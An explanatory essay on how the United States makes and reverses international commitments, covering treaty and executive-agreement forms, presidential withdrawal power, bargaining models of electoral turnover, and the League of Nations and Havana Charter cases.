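# Electoral turnover and the reversibility of US international commitments

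## How the United States makes and ends international commitments

The United States makes hundreds of commitments to other countries every year, from defence pacts to arrangements for sharing information between regulators. A commitment here is any promise to other states about future American conduct, whether or not it creates a legal duty. Many of these promises run for decades, while a president serves four or eight years. After a turnover, meaning a change of the party that holds the presidency or a chamber of Congress, the newcomers may choose reversal, which is any act that ends a commitment or empties it of content. An American government might also promise to hold back certain advanced AI capabilities or to share the benefits of AI with other countries, and a later one could reverse those promises too. Whether a promise holds under the next administration depends partly on the legal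 form the president chose for it.

### Four legal forms

An Article II treaty, named for its source in the Constitution, needs the most domestic approval. Two thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 attend, must consent before the president can ratify it. A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary majorities in both chambers, which can approve it after the negotiation or pass a statute beforehand authorising agreements of that kind. A sole executive agreement needs no vote because it rests on powers the Constitution gives the president directly. Most accounts treat those powers as narrow. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) gives the recognition of foreign governments and the settlement of claims as typical subjects of such agreements.

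All three forms are binding and count as treaties under international law, so a foreign partner has the same legal claim whichever one the United States uses. The forms differ in how many American politicians must agree to them.

A political commitment is an international promise that creates no legal obligation. If the United States breaks one, the other side has no claim to reparations. The executive branch maintains that it can make such promises on almost any topic without asking Congress. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran took this form, and so did the emissions pledge in the Paris Agreement on climate change, where the negotiators wrote "should" instead of "shall". When members of Congress asked why the Iran deal was not a treaty, John Kerry, then secretary of state, answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore."

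The two sides sometimes disagree about whether an agreement is binding. Iran insisted that the nuclear deal was binding, while the United States considered it nonbinding. The State Department told Congress that a 2019 migration agreement with Mexico was binding, but according to a US government lawyer, Mexico considered it nonbinding.

American officials have sometimes been open about how little such a promise binds their successors. Bradley and colleagues recount that Robert Lansing, Woodrow Wilson's secretary of state, told senators in 1919 that his understanding with Japan over China would last only "as long as the President and the State Department want to continue that policy". But they also recount that William Howard Taft, as secretary of war, described an arrangement over the Panama Canal as revocable at will, yet it outlived Theodore Roosevelt's administration because later administrations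 continued to observe it.

International commitments of any form have to be carried out domestically. Presidents often do this through executive orders, which are written instructions to the executive branch, or through regulations, which agencies issue under powers granted by Congress. Barack Obama used an executive order in 2016 to carry out part of the Iran deal, and his agencies wrote emissions rules under existing statutes to support the Paris pledge. A successor can revoke an executive order on the first day in office. A regulation usually takes longer to undo, since the agency has to propose a replacement, take comments and defend the result in court. Sometimes a statute leaves the decision to the president. Congress had let the president decide whether to waive sanctions on Iran, so the next president could reimpose them under the same laws, according to the Congressional Research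 Service's *Withdrawal from the Iran Nuclear Deal*.

### Kinds of reversal

There are at least six ways to go back on a commitment, and they need different people in Washington to act.

| Reversal | What happens | Who can bring it about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal to ratify | The president signs, but the agreement never takes effect for the United States | More than a third of the senators present, or a president who never seeks their consent |
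| Removal of a signature | The United States gives notice that it no longer intends to join | The president |
| Withdrawal | The United States formally leaves, usually after a notice period | In practice, the president |
| Breach while remaining a party | The United States stays in and acts against the terms | The president, or Congress through a conflicting law |
| Loss of funding | The promise stands, but the money stops | Congress, by not appropriating it; a president, by not asking for it or (more contentiously) not spending it |
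| Expiry | The term runs out without a renewal | Whoever holds office at the time |

Breach and loss of funding are easy to miss in a count of reversals because the United States formally remains a party. It seems fair to count expiry as a reversal when a successor could have renewed the agreement and chose not to, but not when both sides had finished what they set out to do. A president can end a political commitment without any of these steps by no longer complying with it.

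### Who may end an agreement

Most treaties contain a notice clause, which lets a party withdraw after notifying the others and waiting a set time. Treaties can also end by mutual agreement or after a breach, according to Justia's *Interpretation and Termination of Treaties as International Compacts*. The notice clause governs withdrawal between the states but does not determine who in the US government may send the notice. The Constitution requires the Senate's consent to make a treaty but, as the Federation of American Scientists (2017) noted, does not specify how to end one. Mulligan (2018), in *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, a report written for Congress, describes a long-standing debate between the legislative and executive branches over the procedure.

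In practice, control over ending treaties has shifted largely to the president. According to a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, presidents in the nineteenth century generally sought approval from Congress or the Senate before ending a treaty. That began to change early in the twentieth century, and under Franklin Roosevelt it became normal for presidents to act alone. Few people objected until Jimmy Carter, as part of recognising the government in Beijing, gave notice to end the 1954 mutual defence treaty with Taiwan.

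Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The district court sided with them, holding that historical practice required the Senate to take part, but the appeals court ruled for Carter on the merits, according to Oxford University Press' *Goldwater v. Carter*. On 13 December 1979 the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed without hearing oral argument. Six justices voted for dismissal, but the Congressional Research Service notes that no opinion had five votes.

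The justices disagreed over whether courts could decide the dispute. William Rehnquist, writing for four of them, called it a political question, meaning one that the Constitution leaves to the elected branches. He reasoned that the Constitution does not say how to end a treaty, that different treaties probably call for different procedures, and that the case concerned foreign relations. Lewis Powell rejected this reasoning but also voted to dismiss. He thought courts could decide such a case, but that this one had come too early because only a few members of Congress had sued, the Senate had not taken a final vote on a resolution about ending defence treaties, and neither chamber had rejected Carter's claim. Thurgood Marshall cast the sixth vote to dismiss without giving reasons.

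Powell answered Rehnquist with a good counterexample. If a president announced that a defence treaty would take effect even though the Senate had rejected it, that would also be a dispute between the branches over foreign policy, yet any court could tell from the Constitution that the president was wrong.

Of the remaining three justices, Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted a full hearing. Only William Brennan would have ruled for Carter, on the narrow ground that the president alone decides which foreign governments to recognise and the treaty presupposed that Taiwan's government was the government of China. That reasoning would not cover a president who leaves an arms control treaty with a country whose government he continues to recognise. The Court therefore never held that presidents may end treaties alone, but they still do so, as George W. Bush did when he left the Anti-Ballistic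 Missile Treaty with Russia after giving notice in 2001.

Some lawyers dispute the prevailing view that a president can withdraw from international agreements alone. *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that Congress should take part in ending agreements it had a considerable part in making, and extends the argument even to the Paris Agreement and the Iran deal. *Leaving the Twilight Zone* accepts that unilateral withdrawal is allowed on the prevailing view, and considers whether Congress can protect a treaty by passing a statute that forbids the president to leave it, a question that Goldwater did not reach.

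### Party changes and the decline of the treaty

If a president can usually end an agreement alone, a foreign partner has reason to care how often the presidency changes parties. Every change of president since 1993 has also been a change of party. The last president to succeed a member of his own party was George H. W. Bush, who followed Ronald Reagan in 1989. The table lists these changes with the number of Article II treaties that each administration sent to the Senate, which Bradley and colleagues report through 2022.

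| Took office | President | Change of party | Treaties sent to the Senate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 1993 | Bill Clinton | Republican to Democratic | about 23 a year |
| January 2001 | George W. Bush | Democratic to Republican | about 12 a year |
| January 2009 | Barack Obama | Republican to Democratic | about 5 a year |
| January 2017 | Donald Trump | Democratic to Republican | 5 in three and a half years |
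| January 2021 | Joe Biden | Republican to Democratic | 3 in two years |
| January 2025 | Donald Trump | Democratic to Republican | – |

The gap between changes was at first eight years, then four. Two short presidencies are weak evidence of a trend, but a government signing an agreement with Washington today would be rash to count on eight years before the next change.

The right-hand column shows how rarely presidents now use treaties, the form that needs the broadest consent. Executive agreements have not made up for the decline, since their number also fell, from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama. Nonbinding agreements seem to have replaced many of both.

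Nobody had properly counted US nonbinding agreements before Bradley and colleagues, because no law required agencies to report them and most agencies kept no central file. The three law professors collected more than 800 joint statements and communiqués from the White House and the State Department. They also gathered more than 2,400 formal nonbinding agreements from 34 agencies, which took 23 freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits against three departments. They compared these with the full set of binding executive agreements that the State Department reported to Congress between 1989 and 2016. The nonbinding agreements they had found were beginning to outnumber the binding ones.

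The true number of nonbinding agreements is surely higher than the count, because the Defense Department had identified about 6,000 documents that might fall under the request and had handed over only several hundred. Old records are also harder to find than new ones, which makes growth over time look steeper than it was. The paper acknowledges this and also draws on interviews, in which nearly all the officials said that their agencies were relying more on such agreements.

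A count also gives a memorandum on tobacco smuggling the same weight as the Iran deal. More than half of the formal agreements deal with cooperation between regulators, and more than half with exchanging information (many do both). Presidential candidates do not campaign against such agreements. The authors observe that most of the consequential agreements of the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations up to 2023 were nonbinding, which is stronger evidence that political commitments have displaced treaties on large matters.

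The wording of nonbinding agreements can mislead a partner into thinking they are binding. The State Department advises agencies to avoid terms such as "will" and "shall" in these agreements, but 69% of the formal ones contain "will" and 45% contain "shall". About 65% have a clause on termination or withdrawal. A December 2022 law required agencies to report some nonbinding agreements to Congress starting in September 2023, but it excludes those made by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

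Foreign governments notice whether a US commitment is legally binding. When George W. Bush proposed a nonbinding deal to reduce weapons, Vladimir Putin insisted on a legally binding document, in part to ensure that the United States was firmly committed. Other governments accept nonbinding agreements. Agencies in Canada, Australia and India often cannot sign binding agreements on their own authority, so nonbinding ones are quicker for them. How long each form lasts in practice is a separate empirical question.

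### What a new Congress can change

Turnover can also come in the middle of a presidency. On 3 November 2026, with two years left in Trump's term, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They took nine Senate seats from the Republicans, which gives them a majority of 56 to 44 from January 2027, and had gained 42 House seats as of 17 November, according to The New Indian Express' *Democrats flipped nine US Senate seats*. The 56 include two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

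Democrats' 56-seat Senate majority is their largest in 16 years, but it is still too small to make foreign policy. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, the Senate practice of blocking a vote by prolonging debate. Approving a treaty or overriding a veto takes 67 if every senator votes, and Trump has promised to become "Mr. Veto", according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). The AI bills that Democrats have drafted face the same thresholds.

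Only the president negotiates for the United States, signs agreements, submits treaties to the Senate and ratifies them. A Congress that regrets a withdrawal therefore cannot rejoin on the country's behalf, and a few more seats in the 2026 midterms would not have changed that. Franzen (2026) wrote the morning after the election, in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, that the result "does not automatically reverse executive policy".

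The new majority can investigate and vote down nominees. It will control the committees, the subpoenas and the agenda, as the National Law Review explains, and it can keep a treaty it dislikes from coming to a vote. Its strongest power is over spending, because the government needs twelve appropriations bills a year and a majority in either chamber can hold out for or against a particular item. Here too, Congress can stop a payment more easily than it can force one, because it needs the president's signature to fund a commitment but not to refuse funding.

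The election might also affect treaty withdrawals. A Democratic House could pass a resolution against a withdrawal by simple majority, without Trump's signature. Members who then went to court could answer Powell's 1979 objection that neither chamber had rejected the president's claim. Their suit might still fail, because Powell wrote only for himself, and four of his colleagues would have kept the courts out of the dispute however Congress had voted.

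## Why a promise may not bind the next government

A president can usually end an agreement without asking anyone, so foreign governments have reason to wonder what an American promise is worth after its author leaves office. A sceptic would say very little, on four premises:

1. A successor can reverse the promise.
2. Successors will often want to.
3. Reversing it will cost them less than they gain.
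4. Foreign governments foresee this and discount the promise.

If all four hold, even a sincere president cannot make a credible commitment, a promise that others expect the United States to keep because breaking it would hurt the country or be impossible. The United States would lose too, because partners give little in return for a promise they expect to lapse.

### Objections to the four premises

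A new president may be able to leave an agreement but not undo its effects. The president can stop the next payment to a partner but will struggle to recover money the partner has already spent, and nobody can take back information the partner already has. *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) argues that democratic rules for making policy also limit a new leader's opportunities for change. In the United States, those rules protect a commitment best when Congress has written it into a statute, and much less when the president can leave it by sending a letter.

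Whether successors want to reverse a promise depends on its subject. Leeds and Mattes expect new policies from leaders who represent different social interests from their predecessors. But a new party in the White House has no obvious motive to end routine agreements between regulators. Their expectation is much more plausible for promises that divide the parties. It could also apply to restraint in AI, since a leading country's government may sincerely intend to hold back but be replaced by one that doesn't.

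If a new government reverses a commitment, partners can retaliate by withdrawing favours of their own or demanding more for the next agreement. The new government may also find the inherited terms better than having no agreement. Still, a president gains politically at once, while much of the harm falls on later administrations, so reversal can benefit the president even when the country loses.

Partners that doubt a promise will last may still accept it. They can ask for payment in advance, put in less of their own money, or arrange backup elsewhere. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* reports that states with unreliable bilateral allies sign more bilateral alliances. That suggests governments foresee reversal and make agreements anyway, though surveys would be needed to measure how far they distrust the United States in particular.

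### A worked example

Suppose the presidency changes party with probability *p* at each election, and a new party reverses the promise with probability *r*. The promise then survives one election with probability 1 − *pr*, and *n* elections with probability (1 − *pr*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.5, a contested promise (*r* = 0.8) has a 22% chance of surviving three elections, and an uncontroversial one (*r* = 0.2) has a 73% chance. If a promise is safe during the first term, its expected life is 1/(*pr*) terms, or 2.5 terms (ten years) for the contested promise and 10 terms (forty years) for the uncontroversial one.

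A promise's expected life limits how much a partner should invest. If a partner gains $100 million a term from a joint facility, it can expect $250 million in total under the contested promise and $1 billion under the other. Spending more than that up front would lose money on average, even before interest.

These numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on the assumptions. The presidency changed parties at six of the nine elections from 1992 to 2024, which would put *p* at about two thirds. The formula also treats every change of party as equally dangerous to the promise, although in a two-party system every second change brings back the party that made it. The bottom row of the table corrects for this by letting only the rival party reverse the promise, and that party decides again each time it takes office.

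| Assumptions | Contested promise (*r* = 0.8) | Uncontroversial promise (*r* = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *p* = 0.5 | 22% survive three elections; expected life 2.5 terms | 73%; 10 terms |
| *p* = 2/3 | 10%; 1.9 terms | 65%; 7.5 terms |
| *p* = 0.5, only the rival party reverses | 28%; 3 terms | about 80%; 18 terms |

The example also ignores the possibility that a later government restores the promise. If the original party revives it whenever it returns to office, even the contested promise is in force about 60% of the time in the long run. That may be enough for a partner that receives an annual payment, but it is not much use to a partner building something that needs the promise to hold for twenty years without a break.

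Other omissions include partial reversals, reversals by a president of the same party, and cuts made by Congress. Perhaps the most serious is that *r* is not fixed, because the terms of an agreement affect whether a successor wants to leave it and might even affect who wins the election.

### Bargaining in the shadow of an election

*Re-election and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) models negotiations in which one government may lose office. A foreign government wants a joint project, such as a climate agreement, and offers a payment or other concession to get it. The home government is run by either a relatively friendly party or a relatively hostile one, and neither would join on the initial terms. After the first negotiation, the home country holds an election, and then a random shock changes how much it values the project. The winner inherits the existing terms. Either side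 may propose new ones, and if the other refuses, the old terms stand and the home government decides whether to stay or quit.

A successor can get better terms only if its threat to quit is believable, meaning that it would be better off with no agreement than with the inherited terms. In Buisseret and Bernhardt's example, the project is worth 2 to the foreign government and −1 to the party in office, and the inherited agreement pays the home government 0.5. The project's value to the successor is −1 plus a shock that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1.5 and 1.5. If the shock is above 0.5, which happens a third of the time, the successor keeps the agreement unchanged. If it is between −1 and 0.5, which happens half the time, the two sides renegotiate. If it is below −1, which happens a sixth of the time, the project's combined value to the two countries is negative and the agreement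 ends.

If the inherited payment doubles to 1, the agreement survives unchanged half the time and the two sides renegotiate a third of the time, but the chance that it ends is still one sixth. So with a given party in office, generous terms protect a partner against renegotiation but not against termination. The survival formula does not capture this distinction because it allows only two outcomes for an agreement, in force or ended.

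Two British governments obtained better terms from Europe than their predecessors had accepted. The Labour Party opposed the terms on which a Conservative government had joined the European Economic Community in 1973, reopened them after winning office in 1974, and got concessions in exchange for staying. Margaret Thatcher won a rebate of two thirds of Britain's budget contribution in 1984, reportedly by threatening to withhold all of it.

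Whether the prospect of turnover affects the decision to sign depends on whether the agreement influences voters. If it does not, Buisseret and Bernhardt prove that turnover makes no difference. The governments sign whenever the project is worth having now, because the terms they leave behind change how the two countries divide the later gains, not the size of those gains. This is a serious problem for the sceptic's fourth premise, but the result holds only where the partner can start and stop without much loss. It can change if the project has start-up costs, and a government that must build a factory first is in the same position as the one in the survival example.

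Matters change if voters respond to the agreement. A hostile party can more credibly threaten to walk away, so even voters who like the project may elect it as the tougher bargainer. In the model, a voter prefers the hostile party if

*v* ≤ (*v*_friendly + *v*_hostile)/2 + (*v*_foreign − *s*)

where *v* is the value that the voter places on the project, the next three terms are its value to each party and to the foreign government, and *s* is the payment already agreed. The last bracket is what the foreign government could still be made to pay. As *s* rises, that bracket shrinks, and more voters choose the friendly party because they would rather keep the agreement than gamble on a better one.

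A friendly government and its foreign partner both gain from a generous agreement shortly before an election, because it helps the friendly party stay in office. They may sign even when the project's immediate benefits do not justify it, and the partner may pay more than it needs to. A hostile government has reason to avoid a good agreement, because it would make voters more willing to replace that government with the friendly party. A close election can therefore block a deal that both countries would otherwise want.

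Buisseret and Bernhardt point to a finding by Rickard and Caraway that the International Monetary Fund demands milder labour reforms for loans negotiated within six months of an election. That fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that governments resist unpopular reforms just before elections. The model applies only if voters know the terms and vote on them. Greek voters did so during the bailouts that began in 2010, but few American presidential elections seem to have been decided by the terms of an international agreement.

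### Punishing leaders instead of countries

Turnover can also repair trust, according to McGillivray and Smith's *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000). They observe that governments often direct their anger at a foreign leader and drop it when that leader goes. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the Gulf War because King Hussein would not enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered money and trade to his son's government, although Jordanian policy had hardly changed.

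The model starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each country does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. In the example, a country gets 4 for cheating a cooperative partner, 3 when both cooperate, 2 when both cheat and 1 when only the partner cheats. If a country that cheats loses all future cooperation, it will keep its promises only when it values a payoff in the next round at least half as much as the same payoff now.

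Suppose instead that partners refuse to cooperate with the leader who cheated but will cooperate with a successor. The citizens can then restore cooperation by replacing the leader, and they will do so if they lose less from the replacement than they gain from renewed cooperation. They may remove the leader even if they wanted the promise broken. A leader who values each round in office at 10 now has far more to lose by cheating, and keeps promises even if the next round counts for only one eleventh as much as this one. McGillivray and Smith (2005) later extended the analysis to a noisier setting in which governments choose how far to cooperate.

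Applied to the United States, this model is the best argument against the premise that reversing a commitment does a president little harm. Foreign partners would punish a president who broke a predecessor's promise, but would not hold it against the next president. The argument depends, however, on conditions that American politics often fails to meet. Second-term presidents cannot run again, so the threat of losing office has little effect on them. Voters can punish the president's party, but the model doesn't specify whether partners should hold a party responsible or only its leader. The leaders of both countries must also be easy to replace. If the other leader is an autocrat, the conditions for cooperation are no better than when countries punish each other as a whole.

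The model also assumes that a leader who loses office never returns. Donald Trump lost the 2020 election and returned to the presidency in January 2025, so any government that had reset its relations with Washington in 2021 had to deal with him again four years later. A fresh start makes sense only if one person caused the problem. If both parties will keep alternating in office and disagreeing about the promise, replacing the president leaves most of the risk.

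### Whether democracies keep promises better

Many scholars think elections make countries more reliable. In *The Democratic Advantage*, Schultz and Weingast (2003) make this case using public debt. Lenders trust a state more when they can punish its leaders for defaulting, and liberal institutions give them ways to do so. Schultz and Weingast conclude that states with these institutions, other things equal, borrow more easily and pay lower interest.

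Saiegh, however, found that democracies in the developing world are more likely than autocracies to reschedule their debts, and that their interest rates do not differ systematically, according to Kalyanpur on the blog The Price of Power. Schultz and Weingast's argument relies on lenders who belong to the domestic political system. A foreign government that holds an American promise is more like a foreign lender, because it cannot punish a default by voting.

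Someone inside the country therefore has to defend the promise. Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) focuses on legislatures and connects international cooperation with the demand for credibility, as Alm and Burkhart explain in their review. Brett Ashley Leeds emphasises leaders' fear of losing office. Her 1999 study, which McGillivray and Smith summarise, found in a large sample that pairs of democracies cooperate more than other pairs of states.

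The evidence on turnover is mixed. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) uses data on leaders who came to power with different domestic supporters from their predecessors to examine whether they kept military alliances. Buisseret and Bernhardt list it among studies arguing that the prospect of turnover makes governments less likely to leave or renegotiate agreements, and cite Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004) for the opposite view.

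Myrick (2026) says in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, an interview about her book, that polarisation may be eroding whatever advantage democracies had. Polarised voters care more about the policy they want than about the proper procedure for entering or leaving agreements. A polarised Congress is worse at checking the president, so presidents make and break promises alone, often in forms that need no support from the other party.

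Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to imaginary foreign crises. Half read that Kamala Harris was president and half that Trump was, but the president's response was the same in both versions. People tended to approve of the response when the president was from their own party and disapprove when the president was from the other. If voters judge broken promises the same way, a president who breaks one can count on the support of roughly half the electorate, and McGillivray and Smith's mechanism becomes much weaker.

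In *The Myth of a Bipartisan Golden Age for U.S. Foreign Policy*, Friedman (2024) disputes the idea that the parties used to agree and no longer do. He argues that both still support the core of early Cold War policy: military superiority, defence of allies, trade and work with international institutions. The Senate approved NATO by 82 votes to 13 in 1949 and reaffirmed its commitment by 100 to 0 in 2017, after Trump had questioned the alliance. Public support for NATO has hardly changed since its founding.

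The supposed golden age was also full of conflict. Congress refused to approve the International Trade Organization, a forerunner of the World Trade Organization that the Truman administration treated as central to its foreign policy. In the 1950s, 64 senators sponsored the Bricker amendment, which would have made treaties and executive agreements invalid unless Congress passed laws to carry them out. It failed by one vote, and only after Eisenhower promised to join no more United Nations treaties on economic and social matters. Friedman concludes that the parties fight more today because presidents attempt more, on matters such as climate change that never had bipartisan support.

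This history counts against a simple version of either view. American democracy did not make presidents' promises on trade or human rights reliable in the 1950s, when polarisation was lower, and polarisation has not destroyed support for NATO. But Friedman's division between old and new commitments is somewhat convenient for his argument. He puts aid to Ukraine outside the old consensus because Ukraine is not a treaty ally. Yet defending countries from invasion was an important part of that consensus, and just over half of House Republicans voted against the aid in April 2024.

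Agreement between the parties offers limited protection when a president can act alone. Friedman himself warned before the 2024 election that Trump might renounce NATO or raise tariffs sharply, and attributed this risk to Trump's own beliefs rather than to a division between the parties. In the worked example, support from both parties lowers *r*, but not to zero.

Myrick and Friedman agree on more than their titles suggest. They would both expect new promises backed by only one party to last the shortest time. Myrick notes that foreign policy divides American parties less than it divides those of South Korea, Taiwan or Israel, and that defence spending and technological competition still attract support from both parties. Friedman lists AI regulation among the areas where he expects the parties to cooperate least.

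### Whether a government should bind its successors

Even if a president could make a promise irreversible, it is not obvious that he or she should. Voters who elect a candidate for pledging to leave an agreement can fairly complain if the winner cannot leave it. Thomas Jefferson made a more general form of this complaint to James Madison in 1789, writing that one generation has no right to bind another and that laws and public debts should lapse after about 19 years. Madison replied that some debts pay for things that later generations also need, such as defence against conquest.

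Madison's point also applies to international promises. Later voters inherit an agreement's burdens, but they also inherit its benefits, including the concessions that other countries made to get it. They also inherit the ability to make believable promises of their own, which each reversal may weaken. But a treaty that two thirds of the Senate approved has a much better claim to bind the next government than an understanding that one president reached alone, perhaps a few months before an election.

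An exit option can also make an agreement easier to reach, because a government that is unsure how burdensome the agreement will be in ten years may refuse to sign one it cannot leave. Suppose a president has a 20% chance of winning approval for a rigid agreement that would last ten presidential terms, and a 90% chance for a loose one that would last 2.5. Allowing for the chance of rejection, the loose agreement gives its partners an average of 2.25 terms and the rigid one 2. Scholars of institutional design, including Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, have studied how rules for renegotiation can help agreements survive.

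But making a commitment more flexible can also make it less credible. In the 1950s Congress widened the use of an "escape clause" that let American producers seek relief from imports that harmed them. The clause made tariff cuts easier to accept at home and, as Friedman notes, made American promises to cut tariffs less credible abroad. A notice period is a reasonable compromise for many agreements, since it leaves voters free to change course and gives partners time to adjust. How much time partners need depends on how heavily they have relied on the agreement. A year is plenty for a regulator that has been sharing files, but far too short for a country that has closed its own weapons programme in reliance on an American guarantee.

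## Agreements signed but never ratified

When a president signs a treaty that needs ratification, the United States signals that it intends to join but is not yet bound by the terms. If it never ratifies, the other signatories have no legal claim to what the treaty promised, though they would if the United States broke an agreement already in force. They may still be worse off, because they often make concessions to get the American signature and cannot easily take them back from the other countries that signed.

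Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, distinguishes voluntary from involuntary defection. In voluntary defection, a government breaks its word because it benefits from doing so. In involuntary defection, a negotiator cannot deliver because people at home withhold their approval. Putnam describes a negotiator who bargains at two tables, one with foreigners and one with domestic groups, and he calls the range of agreements that the domestic groups would approve the "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

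The two-thirds rule shrinks the American win-set, the range of agreements that could be ratified. If all 100 senators were ranked from most to least supportive of a treaty, an ordinary majority would need the 51st, but an Article II treaty needs the 67th, who will accept far fewer versions of it. A small win-set can help American negotiators. Jimmy Carter's secretary of state repeatedly warned Panama that a new canal treaty had to satisfy 67 senators, which was a good reason to refuse further concessions. But the rule also makes partners warier, and they may demand more to compensate for the risk of a failed vote. They also have to guess whether a president who blames the Senate really wanted the agreement.

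### The League of Nations

Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, went to Paris in December 1918 to negotiate the peace with Germany, a month after the Republicans won control of the Senate. He took no senators to the talks, which offended the Senate, according to Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles*. The treaty he signed in June 1919 also created the League of Nations, an organisation meant to prevent another world war. By then Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader in the Senate, chaired the committee that would examine the treaty.

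The main dispute was over Article X, in which League members promised to protect one another's territory and independence from outside attack. Opponents argued that it handed America's war powers to the League's Council (Roads to the Great War, 2023). Between 12 and 18 senators, known as the Irreconcilables, rejected the League on any terms. Lodge led a larger group that would accept it with conditions, and most Democrats wanted the treaty as Wilson had signed it.

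Lodge failed to amend the treaty's text in September but attached 14 reservations, which are statements of the terms on which a country joins. Each reservation needed only a simple majority, which the Republicans had. On 7 November the Senate voted 48 to 40 to make ratification depend on three of the four main Allies accepting the reservations, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 70*. The next day it voted 50 to 35 to let Congress take the United States out of the League by concurrent resolution, which a president cannot veto. Senators were therefore trying to stop presidents from controlling withdrawal 60 years before Goldwater's lawsuit.

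Democratic senators urged Wilson to accept Lodge's terms because they thought the treaty's essentials would survive. Wilson replied that the reservations cut "the very heart out of the treaty", according to Macmillan's *The Fight for the Treaty*. He had begun a national speaking tour on 3 September to rally the public, but he collapsed on 25 September and then had a severe stroke. From his bedroom, he told Democrats to vote against any version with reservations.

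The Senate voted three times on 19 November 1919 and once more on 19 March 1920.

| Vote | For | Against | Short of two thirds by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1919, with reservations | 39 | 55 | 24 |
| November 1919, with reservations, second attempt | 41 | 51 | 21 |
| November 1919, without reservations | 38 | 53 | 23 |
| March 1920, with reservations | 49 | 35 | 7 |

Wilson hoped the 1920 election would be a referendum on the League. The Republican Warren Harding won, and in July 1921 he signed a joint resolution ending the war with Germany. The two countries concluded a separate treaty that August, and the United States never joined the League.

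### Turnover, the two-thirds rule or Wilson

The Republican victory of 1918 made Henry Cabot Lodge chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and gave him the votes to attach his reservations to the Treaty of Versailles. It does not fully explain the treaty's defeat, because approval required 64 votes if all 96 senators attended, and a narrow Democratic majority would still have needed more than a dozen Republicans. Harding was elected after the Senate last rejected the treaty, so his victory explains only why nobody revived it.

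The two-thirds rule decided the Senate's March 1920 vote on the Treaty of Versailles, when 58% of those voting were in favour. In the votes of November 1919, no version of the treaty won even half, so all would have failed under a simple majority rule too. A two-thirds majority was still possible. If at most 18 senators were Irreconcilables, about four fifths of the Senate would have accepted the League in some form, but they were split over which one.

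Wilson did more than anyone to keep the Treaty of Versailles's supporters in the Senate split. At least 17 of the 35 votes against the treaty in March 1920 came from senators who were not Irreconcilables, and seven of them could have given it the required two-thirds majority by switching sides. The Democrats who voted against it on Wilson's instructions were the obvious ones to switch. Even a simple-majority rule might not have brought the treaty into force, since Wilson could still have refused to ratify it.

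Lodge deserves some of the blame too. Putnam suggests that Lodge may have opposed the Treaty of Versailles because he hoped for a second version that he liked better and the Allies would still accept. But Wilson knew by March what the Senate would approve. He was an odd case of involuntary defection, because he badly wanted the United States to join the League but rejected the only terms that had much chance of getting through the Senate.

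### The Havana Charter

The International Trade Organization (ITO) failed under Harry Truman, the same president who had proposed it. His officials published the plan with British support in 1945, and 53 countries signed the final act of the Havana conference that completed its charter in March 1948. According to Toye's *The International Trade Organization*, the ITO would have been a United Nations agency with rules on tariffs, import quotas, commodity agreements and foreign investment. Members could also have taken disputes to the International Court of Justice for a binding ruling.

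The negotiators lost support at home through the concessions they made to win those signatures. To satisfy poorer countries, they agreed that the ITO would automatically approve certain import quotas that protected new industries. American protectionists already feared that any such organisation would become a "superstate". The exceptions also turned supporters of freer trade, including the National Association of Manufacturers, against the charter. Some trade unions opposed it too.

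In May 1948 Clair Wilcox, one of the negotiators, told a private meeting that the charter restricted what other countries were doing but hardly anything that the United States did or wanted to do. This answer to the critics might have won votes in Congress, but he could not give it in public because it would have alienated the foreign governments that still had to ratify.

In April 1949 Truman submitted the Havana Charter as a congressional-executive agreement, which required a simple majority in each chamber rather than two thirds of the Senate. His party had regained control of both chambers in the 1948 election, but Congress never approved the charter. Its strongest advocates, including the chief negotiator, Will Clayton, had left the State Department after the Havana conference, though no election had forced them out. Dean Acheson, who became secretary of state in 1949, supported it with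 less conviction.

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, then took up much of Congress's time. The Democrats kept both chambers in that November's elections, but with smaller majorities. Two weeks later Acheson proposed dropping the ITO to improve the chances of the Trade Agreements Act, which let presidents cut tariffs by agreement with other countries. Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Tuesday, November 21, 1950* (1950) shows that one adviser thought Acheson might trade the ITO for votes on the rest of the programme. In December the administration told other governments that it would not resubmit the charter.

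The simplest explanation for this outcome is that Truman expected to lose and gave up a weak proposal to protect a law he needed more. Neither turnover nor the two-thirds rule can explain it. Putnam argues that an expected rejection can end an agreement before anyone votes. The outcome was still partly a choice, because Truman decided which of the two to fight for.

### The temporary agreement that lasted

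The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a more modest agreement from the same negotiations, lasted 47 years. The United States and 22 other countries concluded it at Geneva in 1947, combining tariff cuts with rules to protect them. They expected the International Trade Organization (ITO) to take over most of the rules. Truman could make the tariff cuts under a 1934 statute that Congress had repeatedly renewed, so he did not seek the Senate's consent.

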